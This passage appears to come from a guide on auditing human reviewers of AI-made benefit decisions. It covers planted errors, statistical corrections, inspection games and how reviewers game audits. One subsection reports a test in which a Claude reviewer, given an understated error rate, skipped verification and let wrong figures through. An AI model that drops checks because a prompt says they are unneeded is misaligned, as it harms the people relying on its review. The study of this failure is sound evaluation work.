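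Neither method suits a reviewer who used to be careful and then stops checking. After 100 catches in a row, it would take 24 consecutive misses to bring the ratio up to 20. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart solves this by not letting good results build up. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* describes how hospitals use one to monitor surgeons. The benefits office would add the logarithm of 2.5 for each miss, subtract the logarithm of 1.2 for each catch, and reset the total to zero whenever it went negative. With the limit set at the logarithm of 20, four misses in a row would trigger a flag even after 100 catches. The chart will eventually flag every good reviewer too, so the office should choose the limit based on how long it wants a good reviewer to go, on average, between false flags.

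### Pooling individual scores towards the group average

Ranking reviewers by their raw scores is misleading when some have had fewer planted errors than others. *Prior Distributions for Ranking Problems* (2016) explains that the cases with the least data tend to crowd the top and bottom of a ranking because chance affects them most. This may have happened at the Montreal laboratory that gave cervical smears a quick check before full screening. *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* reports that its screeners' catch rates ranged from 64% to 100%, but the number of smears per screener ranged from 281 to 6,798. Only about 3% of smears were abnormal, so the screener with 281 would have seen about nine abnormal ones.

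The standard remedy is to pull each score towards the group average, more strongly when there is less data behind it:

pooled estimate = group average + reliability × (reviewer's score − group average)

Reliability is the same measure as for the airport screeners, and it rises with the number of planted errors. RAND's *The Reliability of Provider Profiling* (Adams, 2009), a tutorial on rating doctors, estimates it for pass/fail tests with a beta-binomial model. The model assumes that people's true rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible bell-like curve, and that chance scatters their observed scores around those rates.

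Suppose the benefits office's reviewers have an average catch rate of 50%, and about two-thirds of them are between 35% and 65%. A beta distribution with both parameters equal to 5 fits this description. Pooling then has the same effect as starting every reviewer with five imaginary catches and five imaginary misses:

pooled estimate = (5 + errors caught) ÷ (10 + errors planted)

Pooling gives a new reviewer who has caught all five planted errors an estimated catch rate of 67%. A reviewer who has caught 36 out of 40 gets 82%, although the new reviewer's raw score is higher. If every reviewer has had the same number of planted errors, pooling leaves the ranking unchanged but moves the extreme scores closer to the average.

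RAND cites a rule of thumb that reliability should be at least 90% for conclusions about individuals and 70–80% for conclusions about groups. In this example, reliability after *n* planted errors is *n* ÷ (*n* + 10), so judging individuals would take 90 planted errors, or 18 months at five a month. Airports need even more to reach 70% because their screeners' scores differ less. If a scheme rewarded the quarter of doctors with the highest scores, 16% of those who truly belonged in the top quarter would miss out even at 90% reliability, compared with 29% at 70% reliability.

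Pooling can also make a poor reviewer who has had few tests look better than they are. Someone who misses all five planted errors still gets an estimated catch rate of 33%. The office should use pooled scores to compare reviewers and estimate their catch rates, but missing five out of five is still a good reason to look at a reviewer's files.

### Correcting for the auditor's mistakes

The calculations so far assume that the auditor is always right. Suppose 1% of approvals are wrong, and the auditor finds 90% of those errors but also wrongly faults 2% of correct approvals. The apparent error rate is then:

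0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0288, or 2.88%

This is nearly three times the true rate. If the auditor checked all 19,800 approvals, they would report about 178 real faults and 392 false ones, so 69% of the reported faults would be false. This happens because correct approvals are so much more common than wrong ones that even a 2% mistake rate produces many false faults.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows how to work backwards from the apparent rate to the true one. Solving the equation above for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978:

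true rate = (apparent rate − false-fault rate) ÷ (share of errors the auditor finds − false-fault rate)

In the example, this is (0.0288 − 0.02) ÷ (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.01, which is correct. To estimate the false-fault rate, the office needs files known to be correct as well as the wrong approvals it plants in the audit sample.

However, the correction is very sensitive to the false-fault rate. If the true rate is 2% but the office believes it is 1.5%, it will estimate that 1.6% of approvals are wrong, or about 309 missed errors a month. If it believes the rate is 2.5%, it will estimate 0.4%, or about 86 a month. Even if the office audited 400 files known to be correct and found eight false faults, the false-fault rate could still be anywhere from 1.0% to 3.9%.

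The formula can also give a negative error rate. In an audit of 400 approvals, the auditor in the example would fault about 12 on average. But in nearly one audit in five, the auditor would fault eight or fewer, and the corrected rate would be zero or negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the formula to correct an AI classifier's results, replaces such values with zero. It also assumes that the classifier is as accurate on comparisons between human reviewers as it was on the calibration set, which contained no such comparisons. The benefits office would make a similar assumption if it measured an auditor's accuracy on wage errors and applied that figure to errors about who lives in a household.

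A senior caseworker who settles every disagreement, as in an ordinary re-review, removes most of the false faults and needs less than four hours for 12 files. The office then only has to divide by 0.9 to correct for the errors the auditor missed.

That correction becomes unreliable if the auditor finds few errors. *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* cites research in which people rescreening cervical smears found only 30% of the missed abnormalities, and none of the more serious ones. If screeners catch 80 abnormal smears and miss 20, such a rescreen finds six, and the laboratory calculates a catch rate of 80 ÷ 86, or 93%. This is probably why most US laboratories report catch rates well above 95%, while large blinded studies have found about 80%. Dividing the six by 0.3 gives the correct 20, but finding one or two more or fewer would change the result a lot. *Bias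 and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) likewise warns that the Rogan–Gladen estimate becomes unstable when the checker can barely tell correct answers from wrong ones.

When an auditor who misses many errors finds none, the count cannot be scaled up to allow for the missed ones. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI checker that caught only about a fifth of known fault patterns and reported no faults in one batch of conversations. The paper concludes that a zero from such a checker cannot put an upper limit on the true rate without independent data from people. If the office knows from such data that its auditor finds 30% of errors, it can divide the rule-of-three limit by 0.3. Three hundred clean approvals would then show only that the error rate is probably below 3.3%, rather than below 1%.

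### Calibrating planted errors against natural ones

Ghanem's ratio *ρ* is the miss rate on natural errors divided by the miss rate on planted ones. The office can estimate the natural miss rate through re-review. Suppose the 40 reviewers catch 160 of the month's 200 planted errors, a miss rate of 20%. In the same month, the auditor re-reviews 1,000 approvals and finds ten wrong, which implies 198 missed natural errors. If the auditor was more likely to draw some files than others, this estimate must be weighted accordingly. The office also checks a sample of overrides, as *Error Rates in Cervical Cytological Screening Tests* recommends for positive smears, and confirms that all 200 are real catches. The reviewers therefore missed 198 of 398 natural errors, or about 50%, so *ρ* is 50 ÷ 20 = 2.5.

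With only ten natural errors in the sample, the 95% confidence interval for *ρ* is about 1.6 to 3.8. Six months of the same work would take 1,800 hours of re-review and would narrow the interval to about 2.1 to 3.0 if the AI system and the planted errors stayed the same.

The ratio also changes what the pass mark means. If reviewers miss natural errors 2.5 times as often as planted ones, those who catch 90% of planted errors can be expected to catch only about 75% of natural ones.

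This adjustment works for the office's average but not for every individual. It would give a reviewer who missed half of the planted errors an estimated natural miss rate of 125%. Adjusting the odds instead keeps estimates from exceeding 100%. The office's odds of missing an error are 20 to 80 for planted errors and about 50 to 50 for natural ones, so they are four times as high for natural errors. For the reviewer who missed half of the planted errors, multiplying even odds by four gives a natural miss rate of 80%. This assumes that the odds are higher by the same factor for every reviewer, which the office can't check for one person with five missed errors a month. It could check this for groups by comparing the natural miss rates of the 20 reviewers with the best planted scores and the 20 with the worst.

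## How being audited changes what reviewers do

Reviewers who know that some files contain planted errors have a reason to check every file, since they can't tell which ones are tests. How strong that reason is depends on how much work checking takes and what happens to reviewers who miss an error.

Let *c* be the cost of checking one file, *s* the share of files with a planted error, *g* the amount by which checking raises the catch rate, and *K* the cost to the reviewer of a miss that the auditor detects. Both costs can be in minutes of work, so *K* is the extra work a reviewer would accept to avoid one detected miss. Counting planted errors alone, checking pays if:

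*s*·*g*·*K* ≥ *c*

Suppose a quick check takes 3 minutes and raises the catch rate from 10% to 90%, so *g* is 0.8. If 1% of files contain a planted error, *K* has to be at least 3 ÷ (0.01 × 0.8) = 375 minutes, most of a working day. A ten-minute chat with the auditor would not be enough, but a day of retraining might be. If only 0.1% of files contain a planted error, the minimum rises to 3,750 minutes, or more than eight working days. For the full 18-minute check in the benefits office, with planted errors in 1% of files, the minimum is 2,250 minutes, or a working week.

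An office could therefore plant fewer errors and punish misses more harshly, but careful reviewers miss errors too. Suppose a reviewer checks every file and catches 90% of planted errors. If the office plants five a month, the reviewer will miss one about every two months and lose a day each time. If it plants a tenth as many, the same reviewer will miss one about every 20 months and lose more than eight days each time.

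Re-review adds a second term, because the auditor may also find natural errors that the reviewer missed. If the auditor re-reviews a share *a* of approvals, checking pays if:

(*s* + *e*·*a*)·*g*·*K* ≥ *c*

In case B, *e* is 2%, and re-reviewing 25 approvals per reviewer makes *a* about 5%. The new term is then 0.1%, which lowers *K* for the 3-minute check from 375 minutes to about 340. The drop is small because the auditor rereads only one in 20 approvals that contain a natural error, whereas the software detects every planted error that a reviewer misses. An office that relied on re-review alone would need a *K* of 3,750 minutes, and more if its auditor overlooked some errors.

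Few reviewers will do this calculation, and the bonus in *Bias in the Loop* did not meaningfully change accuracy. The inequality still helps identify schemes that give reviewers almost no reason to check, such as one that plants a single error in 1,000 files and sends only a polite email to reviewers who miss it.

### Why both sides randomize

Game theorists study this kind of conflict as an inspection game, in which an inspector with limited resources tries to stop someone from breaking a rule. The subject grew out of work on arms control in the 1960s, and *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys its later uses in auditing, accounting and environmental surveillance. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) gives a simple version involving ticket inspections on public transport in Munich.

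If inspectors checked every passenger, everyone would buy a ticket and the inspections would be a waste of money. If the inspectors then went home, passengers would stop paying, and inspections would be worthwhile again. Any predictable choice by one side gives the other a reason to change, so both sides randomize. The game is in equilibrium when neither side can gain by changing its rate:

share of passengers inspected = fare ÷ fine

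share of passengers without a ticket = cost of inspecting one passenger ÷ fine

With a fare of 3 euros, a fine of 60 euros and an inspection cost of 1.50 euros, inspectors would check 5% of passengers, and 2.5% of passengers would travel without a ticket. Replacing the fare with the work of checking and the fine with *g*·*K* turns the first formula into the reviewer's inequality at the break-even point.

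The second formula shows why an office should not cut back its audits whenever scores look good. Reviewers who expect the cutback can relax until the audits resume. The office does better as what Avenhaus and colleagues call a leader, an inspector who announces a strategy and sticks to it. If it commits publicly to planting errors in 1.5% of files whatever the scores are, and keeps secret only which files, a 3-minute check is always worthwhile for a reviewer with a *K* of 375 minutes.

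In equilibrium, the fines would exactly cover the cost of inspections. Munich's city treasurer complained in 1997 that they covered only about half, although the inspection rate was close to the one the formula gave. Avenhaus suggests that regular fare dodgers often recognized the inspectors in time, and that the inspectors paid too little attention to differences between passengers, such as when they travelled. He also points to arms-control research in which inspectors must focus on the places where cheating is most profitable. In the benefits office, these would be the files that take longest to check. If a 3-minute file needs a 1% chance of a planted error, a 9-minute file needs 3%.

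Reviewers can also keep count of how many audits are left. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses a game in which the inspector has a fixed number of inspections and the other side sees each one. If there is one inspection in four weeks, and the penalty for a detected violation equals the gain from an undetected one, the inspector's best strategy is to inspect in the first week with a probability of one in five. If the inspection is still unused, the probability rises to one in four in the second week and one in three in the third, and the inspector always uses it in the fourth.

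Under this schedule, someone planning a single violation does equally well by cheating at once or waiting until the inspection is over. Von Stengel shows that if the inspector commits to the schedule, the other side will obey the rules as long as any inspections remain. After that, nothing deters a violation. Similarly, a reviewer who knows that everyone gets exactly five planted errors a month, and sees a message after each, can stop checking after the fifth. This strategy doesn't work if each file has an independent chance of being a test.

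### What tax audits do to later behaviour

Tax authorities have produced the best evidence on whether random audits change behaviour. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports a field experiment with a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. The following year, it sent randomly chosen people in both groups letters threatening an audit. The experiment could therefore test the effects of both having been audited and expecting an audit.

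Both the earlier audits and the letters led people to declare more of the income they reported themselves. Neither affected the income that third parties such as employers reported for them, where there was almost no evasion to deter. Audits of reviewers may also have the most effect where no other check exists. If software already compares each wage with the employer's return, planting more wage errors will probably change little. The effect of the letters suggests that the office should tell reviewers about its audits in advance.

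The effects of an audit can last for years. In *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits*, Advani, Elming and Shaw (2023) studied a random audit programme in the UK covering more than 53,000 returns. They found that audits raised reported tax for five years, but only among people whose returns had contained errors. This increase brought in 60–65% of the total revenue from the audits, more than came from correcting the errors the auditors found.

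Some of this effect may come from learning the rules rather than from fear. *Dynamic effects of tax audits and the role of intentions* (Christiansen, 2024) used a random audit programme covering more than 17,000 returns, in which auditors judged how willing self-employed people were to comply. People who had made mistakes through inattention or misunderstanding complied better afterwards. After five years, the extra revenue from them was 340% of the tax the audit had uncovered. This is a good argument for showing reviewers what they missed, even if no penalty follows.

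Audits can also backfire. In laboratory experiments, some people cheat more just after an audit because they think another is unlikely soon. Economists call this the bomb-crater effect, after the belief that a second bomb never lands in the same crater. A reviewer who has just dealt with a planted error may relax for the same reason, even if the next file is as likely as any other to be a test.

*Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025) found a similar drop after some real audits. It compared about 17,000 self-employed Americans whose 2014 returns were audited with 360,000 whose returns were not, after weighting the groups to match on more than 200 characteristics.

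| Type of audit | Start of audit | Change in reported tax afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Face to face | Before the next year's return | +42% |
| Face to face | After the next year's return | +21% |
| By mail | Before the next year's return | −3% in the first year, −6% in the second |
| By mail | After the next year's return | +26% |

The tax authority had chosen whom to audit, so unmeasured differences between the groups could explain part of these results. Nobody knows why early mail audits reduced reported tax when late ones raised it, but Beer and colleagues cite a survey in which most people who had been through a mail audit said they had never been audited. A reviewer who gets an automated message after missing a planted error may not take it seriously either.

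The tax evidence is better for predicting the direction of an effect than its size, because a tax evader keeps money and may go years without an audit, while a careless reviewer saves a few minutes per file and might be tested every week.

### How much checking is worthwhile

Reviewers can also check part of a file, for example by reading one payslip out of six. *Counting the Bandages* models how long a sensible person would keep looking. The first few minutes are the most productive:

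chance of finding an error that is there = 1 − exp(−*t* ÷ *κ*)

Here *t* is the checking time and *κ* is the average time it takes to find an error. The best checking time depends on how often the AI system is wrong, compared with a threshold below which checking isn't worthwhile:

threshold = *κ* ÷ (cost of a missed error − cost of repairing a found one)

best checking time = *κ* × ln(*e* ÷ threshold)

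In the paper's example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and missing it is as bad as losing 600 minutes. The threshold is 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or about 0.85%. If the AI system is wrong 10% of the time, the reviewer should check for about 12 minutes and will catch 92% of errors. If it is wrong 2% of the time, the reviewer should check for about 4 minutes and will catch 58%.

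In both cases, 0.85% of files still contain an error after review. In this model, a more accurate AI system therefore saves time but does not reduce the number of missed errors until it is so accurate that checking is no longer worthwhile. Another reason people might miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare is that they may be sensibly spending less time on each file.

In the model, the reviewer bears the whole loss from a missed error, but in the benefits office the claimant bears most of it. If the reviewer felt only a tenth of the loss, or 60 minutes, the threshold would rise to 5 ÷ 50 = 10%. With a system that was wrong 2% of the time, the reviewer would then have no selfish reason to check. An audit makes the reviewer bear a larger share of the loss.

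Trusting the AI system too much has a similar effect. In the same example, a reviewer who believes the system is wrong 1% of the time, when it is actually wrong 10% of the time, spends about 12 fewer minutes on each file. Once the extra missed errors are included, the total loss is 33.5 minutes per file. Planted errors could reduce this overconfidence and also give reviewers a selfish reason to check.

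#### A test on an AI reviewer

The paper tested two of the model's predictions on an AI reviewer, a version of Anthropic's Claude. The reviewer checked AI-drafted briefs that each contained nine financial figures. It was told to count each look-up as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. Looking up all nine figures would take 27 minutes, so a full check was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error.

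In 120 reviews, the instructions gave the true error rate. The model of checking predicts that effort rises gradually with that rate, but in 96% of these reviews the AI looked up either nothing or all nine lines. When 2% of drafts were wrong, it checked nothing in three-quarters of the reviews. At 5%, close to the break-even point, it checked everything in 54% of them, and at 10% and above it checked everything every time.

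Understating the error rate stopped most of the checking. When 30% of drafts contained an error but the instructions gave the rate as 3%, the AI reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. No briefs went out with a wrong figure when the instructions gave the true rate. Telling the AI to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the 3% figure unverified but still checked nothing.

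This experiment provides no direct evidence about people, because it tested only one AI model. The model's instructions included explicit costs, and comparing those costs was part of following the instructions. An office that uses an AI model as a reviewer should still be careful about what it tells the model, since an outdated accuracy figure could make the model stop checking almost completely.

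### How reviewers can game an audit

An audit that punishes only missed errors can make it safest to reject everything. Suppose a full check takes 18 minutes, 1% of files contain a planted error, and *K* is 2,250 minutes, just enough to make checking worthwhile. A false override costs the reviewer only the 5 minutes it takes to write a reason. Ignoring natural errors, the average cost per file is:

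| What the reviewer does | Work of checking | Expected penalty for misses | Cost of false overrides | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves after a glance | 0 | 20.25 | 0 | 20.25 minutes |
| Checks fully | 18 | 2.25 | 0 | 20.25 minutes |
| Rejects without reading | 0 | 0 | 4.95 | 4.95 minutes |

A selfish reviewer would reject every file, and claimants would wait while someone else did the checking. Raising *K* would make rejection more attractive. To prevent this defensive overriding, the office has to set the penalty for a false override above about 20 minutes of the reviewer's time, for example by returning the file for a full check. The extra false alarms in Wolfe and colleagues' experiment with bursts of frequent targets suggest a milder form of the problem.

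Reviewers may also look for planted errors instead of checking the files, since these errors can be recognizable, as some projected threats are to airport screeners. If a reviewer can spot 60% of planted errors at a glance and 90% with a 3-minute check, *g* falls from 0.8 to 0.3. *K* then has to rise from 375 to 1,000 minutes to make checking worthwhile. A reviewer who had read nothing would also have a 60% catch rate in the audit.

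Sharing has the same effect, since a reviewer who has heard about a planted file from a colleague can catch it without checking. It is hard to tell how often this happens, because rising scores, like those at the European airport, could also mean that reviewers are getting better at the job. The safest precaution is to use each planted file only once. At five a month for each of 40 reviewers, the benefits office would need 200 new files a month.

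A manager might instead try to stop reviewers from telling each other about planted files by paying a bonus to those who score above their colleagues. In *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors*, a field experiment with more than 80 call-centre workers and over 6,500 calls to donors, pay based on relative performance made workers more productive than a fixed wage did, but it also caused considerable cheating and sabotage of co-workers. A reviewer paid this way might keep quiet about planted files, but might also stop telling colleagues about a confusing new rule.

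#### Effort while watched, and resentment

Some people work carefully only when they think someone is checking. Nagin, Rebitzer, Sanders and Taylor studied this at a call centre by varying how closely the company monitored its staff. A significant share of the staff cheated more when monitoring fell, but many others did not. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators*, staff with below-average attitudes towards their employer logged 79% more "bad calls". The researchers suggest that some employees have a conscience about cheating that depends on how much they sympathize with the employer.

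This is a correlation, and staff who cheat may come to dislike the company for other reasons. If the researchers are right, though, an audit that reviewers resent could weaken the motive that makes them careful when nobody is watching. The inequality can include this motive. Let *M* be the number of minutes of work a reviewer would willingly do to save one claimant from a wrong decision:

*s*·*g*·*K* + *e*·*g*·*M* ≥ *c*

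*M* applies to every natural error, whether or not the auditor would find it. Suppose *M* is 150 minutes, the AI error rate is 2% and *g* is 0.8. Conscience is then worth 2.4 minutes of checking per file. That is most of a 3-minute check, so *K* needs to be only 75 minutes to make up the rest. If resentment of the audit halves *M*, *K* has to triple to 225 minutes. Harsher penalties could increase *K* but also cause more resentment.

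### Rewarding agreement

Reviewers whose scores depend on agreement with an auditor have a reason to give the answer they expect from the auditor, even when they think it is wrong. Facebook's moderators had this incentive, and they often disputed the points they lost. The problem is worse if the office saves money by replacing the auditor with another reviewer and rewarding the two for agreeing.

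Economists use the term peer prediction for schemes that reward people according to how their answers compare with other people's, because nobody has checked which answers are right. These schemes are meant to reward honest work, since a careful reviewer should expect other careful reviewers to reach the same conclusion. They do so if everyone else is working honestly, but they can reward copying just as well if everyone else is copying.

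*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) explains how people can coordinate their answers without effort. Students who grade each other's essays can base their grades on length or formatting, which are visible at a glance. Reviewers of AI decisions have an even better signal, because they all see the AI system's answer. If two reviewers check each file and both approve the AI's answer unread, they always agree and collect every reward for agreeing.

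More elaborate schemes are meant to fix this by paying less for unsurprising agreement. Gao and colleagues prove that no scheme that relies only on people's reports, and works without advance knowledge of how their information is distributed, can guarantee that honest effort is the best outcome for everyone. When careful work takes effort and another signal takes none, there is always some situation in which everyone would be better off coordinating on the effortless signal. This does not mean that people always will, and Gao and colleagues cite several experiments in which participants reported truthfully, as well as one in which they colluded on uninformative answers.

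One compromise is to compare some answers with an auditor's and the rest with a colleague's. Suppose reviewers in the benefits office get a point for each match, and all of a reviewer's colleagues approve everything. If the reviewer catches an error, she scores one point more than those colleagues when the auditor checks that file, but one point less when the office compares her answer with a colleague's. Catching errors therefore raises her expected score only if the auditor checks more than half of the files, however much a point is worth.

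Gao and colleagues compare such combined schemes with a simpler one, in which reviewers get a fixed reward for files the auditor doesn't check. No colleague's answer matters, so each reviewer has to consider only the chance of a spot check:

minimum chance of a spot check = cost of careful work ÷ extra reward for careful work when checked

The reviewer's inequality applies here too. Gao and colleagues prove that, for all the suitable peer-prediction schemes they knew of, combining the scheme with spot checks requires at least as many checks as spot checks alone. Using spot checks alone also gives a stronger guarantee, because careful work is each reviewer's best choice whatever the others do. An earlier study by the same researchers found that a system of this kind worked well over three years in a large university class.

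The proof assumes that the trusted evaluators are unbiased, though they can make random mistakes. An auditor who shares the reviewers' misunderstanding of a rule would not meet this condition. The benefits office can still collect blind second opinions to measure how often people agree, but it should not pay anyone for agreeing.

### The incentives of auditors and managers

Auditors can rubber-stamp too. In case B, most samples of 25 approvals contain no missed errors, so an auditor who reported none without opening a file would usually be right and would save a full working day. Planted errors give reviewers a reason to check, and wrong approvals planted in the audit sample do the same for the auditor, provided someone else plants them.

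A manager who has to report the office's catch rate may be tempted to raise it by planting easier errors, such as typing errors in place of some rule errors. This doesn't have to be dishonest, because easy errors are also quicker to make and harder to dispute. When it could make between one and nine look-ups, the AI reviewer in *Counting the Bandages* caught 89% of the errors that used another company's figure, but only 44–67% of the other kinds. A manager with such results could raise the average by dropping the difficult kinds as "unrealistic".

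The manager may also prefer not to know about a problem that would be expensive to fix. If the audit shows that reviewers need 18 minutes a file and the quota allows five, the office has to hire more people or admit that its human review doesn't work. A count of completed reviews, like Robodebt's, wouldn't reveal the problem.

An auditor who earns a bonus for each fault has an incentive to report too many, and might plant errors that no reasonable reviewer could find or treat defensible decisions as wrong. The office should therefore pay auditors the same whatever they find, and have other people check a sample of their work.

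These conflicts are the main argument for outside auditors. Avenhaus describes how, in arms control, an international authority verifies that states keep to a treaty, because a state that wanted to break it could not credibly inspect itself. An outside auditor of the benefits office would have no quota to defend or colleagues to protect, and would be less likely to share the office's misunderstandings of the law.

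Outside auditors have weaknesses too. They may not know which mistakes the AI system makes, and a firm that wants the office to renew its contract has a reason to be lenient. They also depend on the office for access to data, and Eticas never got that access for its audit of VioGén.

The office's own caseworkers could suggest realistic errors and test whether a careful reviewer could find them. An outside auditor could then choose the final mix of errors, draw the random samples and keep the answer key. Another public body should appoint and pay the auditor, and the auditor's right to see the files and publish the results should be agreed before anyone has seen those results.

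## From an audit result to a finding and a remedy

Suppose reviewers in the benefits office catch 160 of the month's 200 planted errors. The manager can see from this 80% catch rate that something needs fixing, but not whether to hire staff, rewrite a rule or discipline someone. To find out, the auditor has to sort the 40 misses by cause, using review times, the log of opened documents, debriefs and blind second opinions.

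Suppose that in 24 of the 40 cases, the reviewer never opened the payslip that exposed the error. In 11, the reviewer opened it and approved the award without comment. In the other five, the reviewer saw the error and approved the award anyway. Training might help with the 11 but would probably do little about the other 29.

| Evidence | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Most reviewers approve within seconds and leave payslips unopened | Too little time | Smaller caseload |
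| One reviewer does this, while colleagues with the same work read the files | Individual neglect | Warning and retest, then discipline |
| Blind readers get the same files wrong | Missing documents or a confusing rule | Better information or clearer guidance |
| Blind readers get the files right, but reviewers read the payslip and still approve | Influence of the AI system's answer | Training on real AI errors, or a different display |
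| Reviewers notice errors but approve them | Pressure or lack of authority | Power to override without a manager's consent |
| The catch rate stays low after these changes | Human review does not work for this task | Stop claiming that a person checks each decision |

Studying the 40 misses can explain only why reviewers miss planted errors. If the same reviewers catch just half of the AI system's own errors, they may be missing the rest for other reasons, so the auditor should sort the errors found in re-review in the same way. By then the reviewer may not remember the file, but the log will still show which documents they opened.

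### Choosing a remedy

Very short reviews often have a cause outside the reviewer's control, which urging reviewers to be more diligent won't fix. For example, if reviewers have 150 hours for 500 files but spend 110 of those hours answering claimants' calls, they have less than five minutes per file instead of 18.

The office can test whether a smaller caseload would help by halving it for ten randomly chosen reviewers. This would shift 2,500 files a month, or five full caseloads, to other people, so the office should check that the change works before extending it to everyone. If the ten catch 90% of planted errors and the other 30 still catch 80%, four months of results would be enough to rule out chance.

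Discipline is fair only if the reviewer had the time, documents and authority to do the job, knew what it involved, and kept approving files without reading them after a warning. The EDPS warns against scapegoating the operator. When a controller misses a critical alert, for example, it recommends asking why the system let alerts pile up and why the procedures gave too little guidance, instead of why the controller didn't act.

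Blind second opinions help identify tasks that reviewers can't do. Suppose blind readers reach the correct award in 90% of files with a wage error, but in only 30% of files with an error about who lives in the household. Telling reviewers to look harder at household claims would achieve little. If a senior caseworker with plenty of time can work out the right answer from the file, reviewers need training or a clearer rule. If the senior caseworker can't either, the file lacks a document, such as a tenancy agreement, and the office has to get it before anyone can review the claim properly.

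When reviewers read the payslip and still accept the wrong wage, the office can train them on the AI system's past mistakes. The EDPS recommends this because research has shown that seeing a system fail during training can reduce automation bias. The office can also use the planted errors that reviewers missed as training material, but it can't plant them again afterwards.

Adding an explanation to the screen is riskier. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written cases. The clinicians chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation.

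Training and explanations will not help a reviewer who sees the errors but approves them anyway. The EDPS also describes experiments on hiring and lending by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, in which 1,400 professionals tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, even when nobody had stated those interests. A written right to override is therefore not enough if managers still praise the fastest team. Overrides should take effect without a manager's signature. Debriefs should be confidential, because otherwise a reviewer who fears her manager will say she missed an error that she saw.

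Some offices won't be able to afford real review or will find that it doesn't work, and they should stop telling claimants that a person checks every decision. They can have caseworkers decide without the AI system, or treat the decisions as automated and follow the stricter rules for automated decisions. The EDPS recommends presuming that a process is automated whenever the people in it rely heavily on a system's recommendations.

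### When to reopen past approvals

The office should correct every wrong award that the auditor finds, but deciding how far to search for others is harder. If two of the four wrong approvals in a sample of 400 came from holiday payments that the AI system read as monthly wages, about 100 of the month's 198 missed errors may have the same cause. An estimate based on two cases is unreliable, but checking it takes little time. If 1,000 files contain a holiday payment and checking that one line takes three minutes, the search takes 50 hours, or about half an hour for each of the estimated 100 wrong awards.

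Correcting the work of a reviewer who has approved everything unread takes longer. If the AI system is wrong 2% of the time, 2,000 approvals over four months would include about 40 errors. Re-reviewing all 2,000 would take 600 hours, or 15 hours per error. An office that cared only about finding errors could spend that time better elsewhere.

But the other 1,960 claimants also did not get the review the office had promised. If the law required a person's involvement, the decisions on their claims may be defective even though the amounts are right. The office should therefore have someone else review all 2,000, starting with refusals and cuts, because those claimants may be short of money now. In *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office expects organisations to have a process for re-reviewing or overturning decisions if, for example, there is "one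 rogue human reviewer".

If the whole office were like case C, with 1,800 missed errors a month, it could not catch up by re-reviewing old files while new errors kept arriving. It would have to stop the AI system's recommendations from taking effect until review worked. The ICO suggests planning for this with a fallback, such as manual processing, and an agreed period for developers to fix the system.

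Whether an office is legally required to reopen old decisions depends on the benefit and the country. The office should decide before the first audit what result would trigger a wider search, since a manager who already knows how much the search would cost may be tempted to call the errors isolated.

### A monthly programme for the benefits office

A standing programme could consist of the following each month:

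- five planted errors for each of the 40 reviewers, or 200 in all
- re-review of 400 approvals drawn at random
- 300 blind second opinions, 200 on randomly chosen live claims and 100 on files from the planted set with the recommendation removed

This adds 900 judgements a month, or 4.5% of the office's volume. The blind readers get some planted files because 300 live claims would contain only about six wrong recommendations, too few to show whether the AI system's answer misleads reviewers.

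At 18 minutes each, the 900 judgements take 270 hours, or 4.5% of the office's working time. Adjudication adds about 76 hours, mostly because a senior caseworker has to check whether the month's 200 overrides were right. If two experienced caseworkers test each new planted file before use, the testing adds another 120 hours. With all three, the office needs to budget for about 466 hours, which is nearly 8% of its working time and the equivalent of three full-time jobs.

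The next table shows what the office would learn in case B, where the AI system is wrong in 2% of files and reviewers catch half of its errors. It assumes that reviewers catch 80% of planted errors, that blind readers match the AI system on 90% of live claims, and that blind readers reach the planted wrong answer on their own in 10% of the planted files. It also assumes that the auditor finds every error in the re-reviewed files. The ranges are approximate 95% confidence intervals.

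| What the office wants to know | After one month | After four months |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate on planted errors | 74–85% | 77–83% |
| Catch rate on the AI system's own errors | 28–79% | 38–64% |
| Excess agreement with the AI system | 6–14 points | 7–11 points |
| Extra planted errors accepted because the AI's answer is visible | 2–18 points | 6–14 points |
| Catch rate of one reviewer who catches 80% of planted errors | 38–96% | 58–92% |

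One month of auditing is enough to rule out a disaster like case C, in which the auditor would find about 36 wrong approvals among the 400 instead of four. It is also enough to reveal a shared problem, such as reviewers not opening payslips, because the office has logs and debriefs for the 40 planted errors that reviewers missed. But the office can't yet tell whether reviewers catch a third or three-quarters of the AI system's own errors, and it knows almost nothing about any individual reviewer.

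After four months, the auditor will have found about 16 natural errors that reviewers missed, enough to see whether one cause dominates. Each reviewer will have reviewed 20 planted errors. The earlier pass mark, which flags anyone who catches 15 or fewer, assumed that a good reviewer catches 90%. If everyone catches 80%, it would flag about 15 of the 40 reviewers by chance. When the average is this low, the office should fix the shared causes first. Meanwhile, it could look closely at anyone who catches 11 or fewer, since a reviewer with an 80% catch rate has a 1% chance of doing that badly.

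The four-month figures also assume that nothing changes. If the office cuts caseloads after the second month, it shouldn't combine the two months of results from before the change with the two from after. The office still shouldn't delay a remedy to get a cleaner estimate, because reviewers are missing about 200 errors a month.

### Human review in British law

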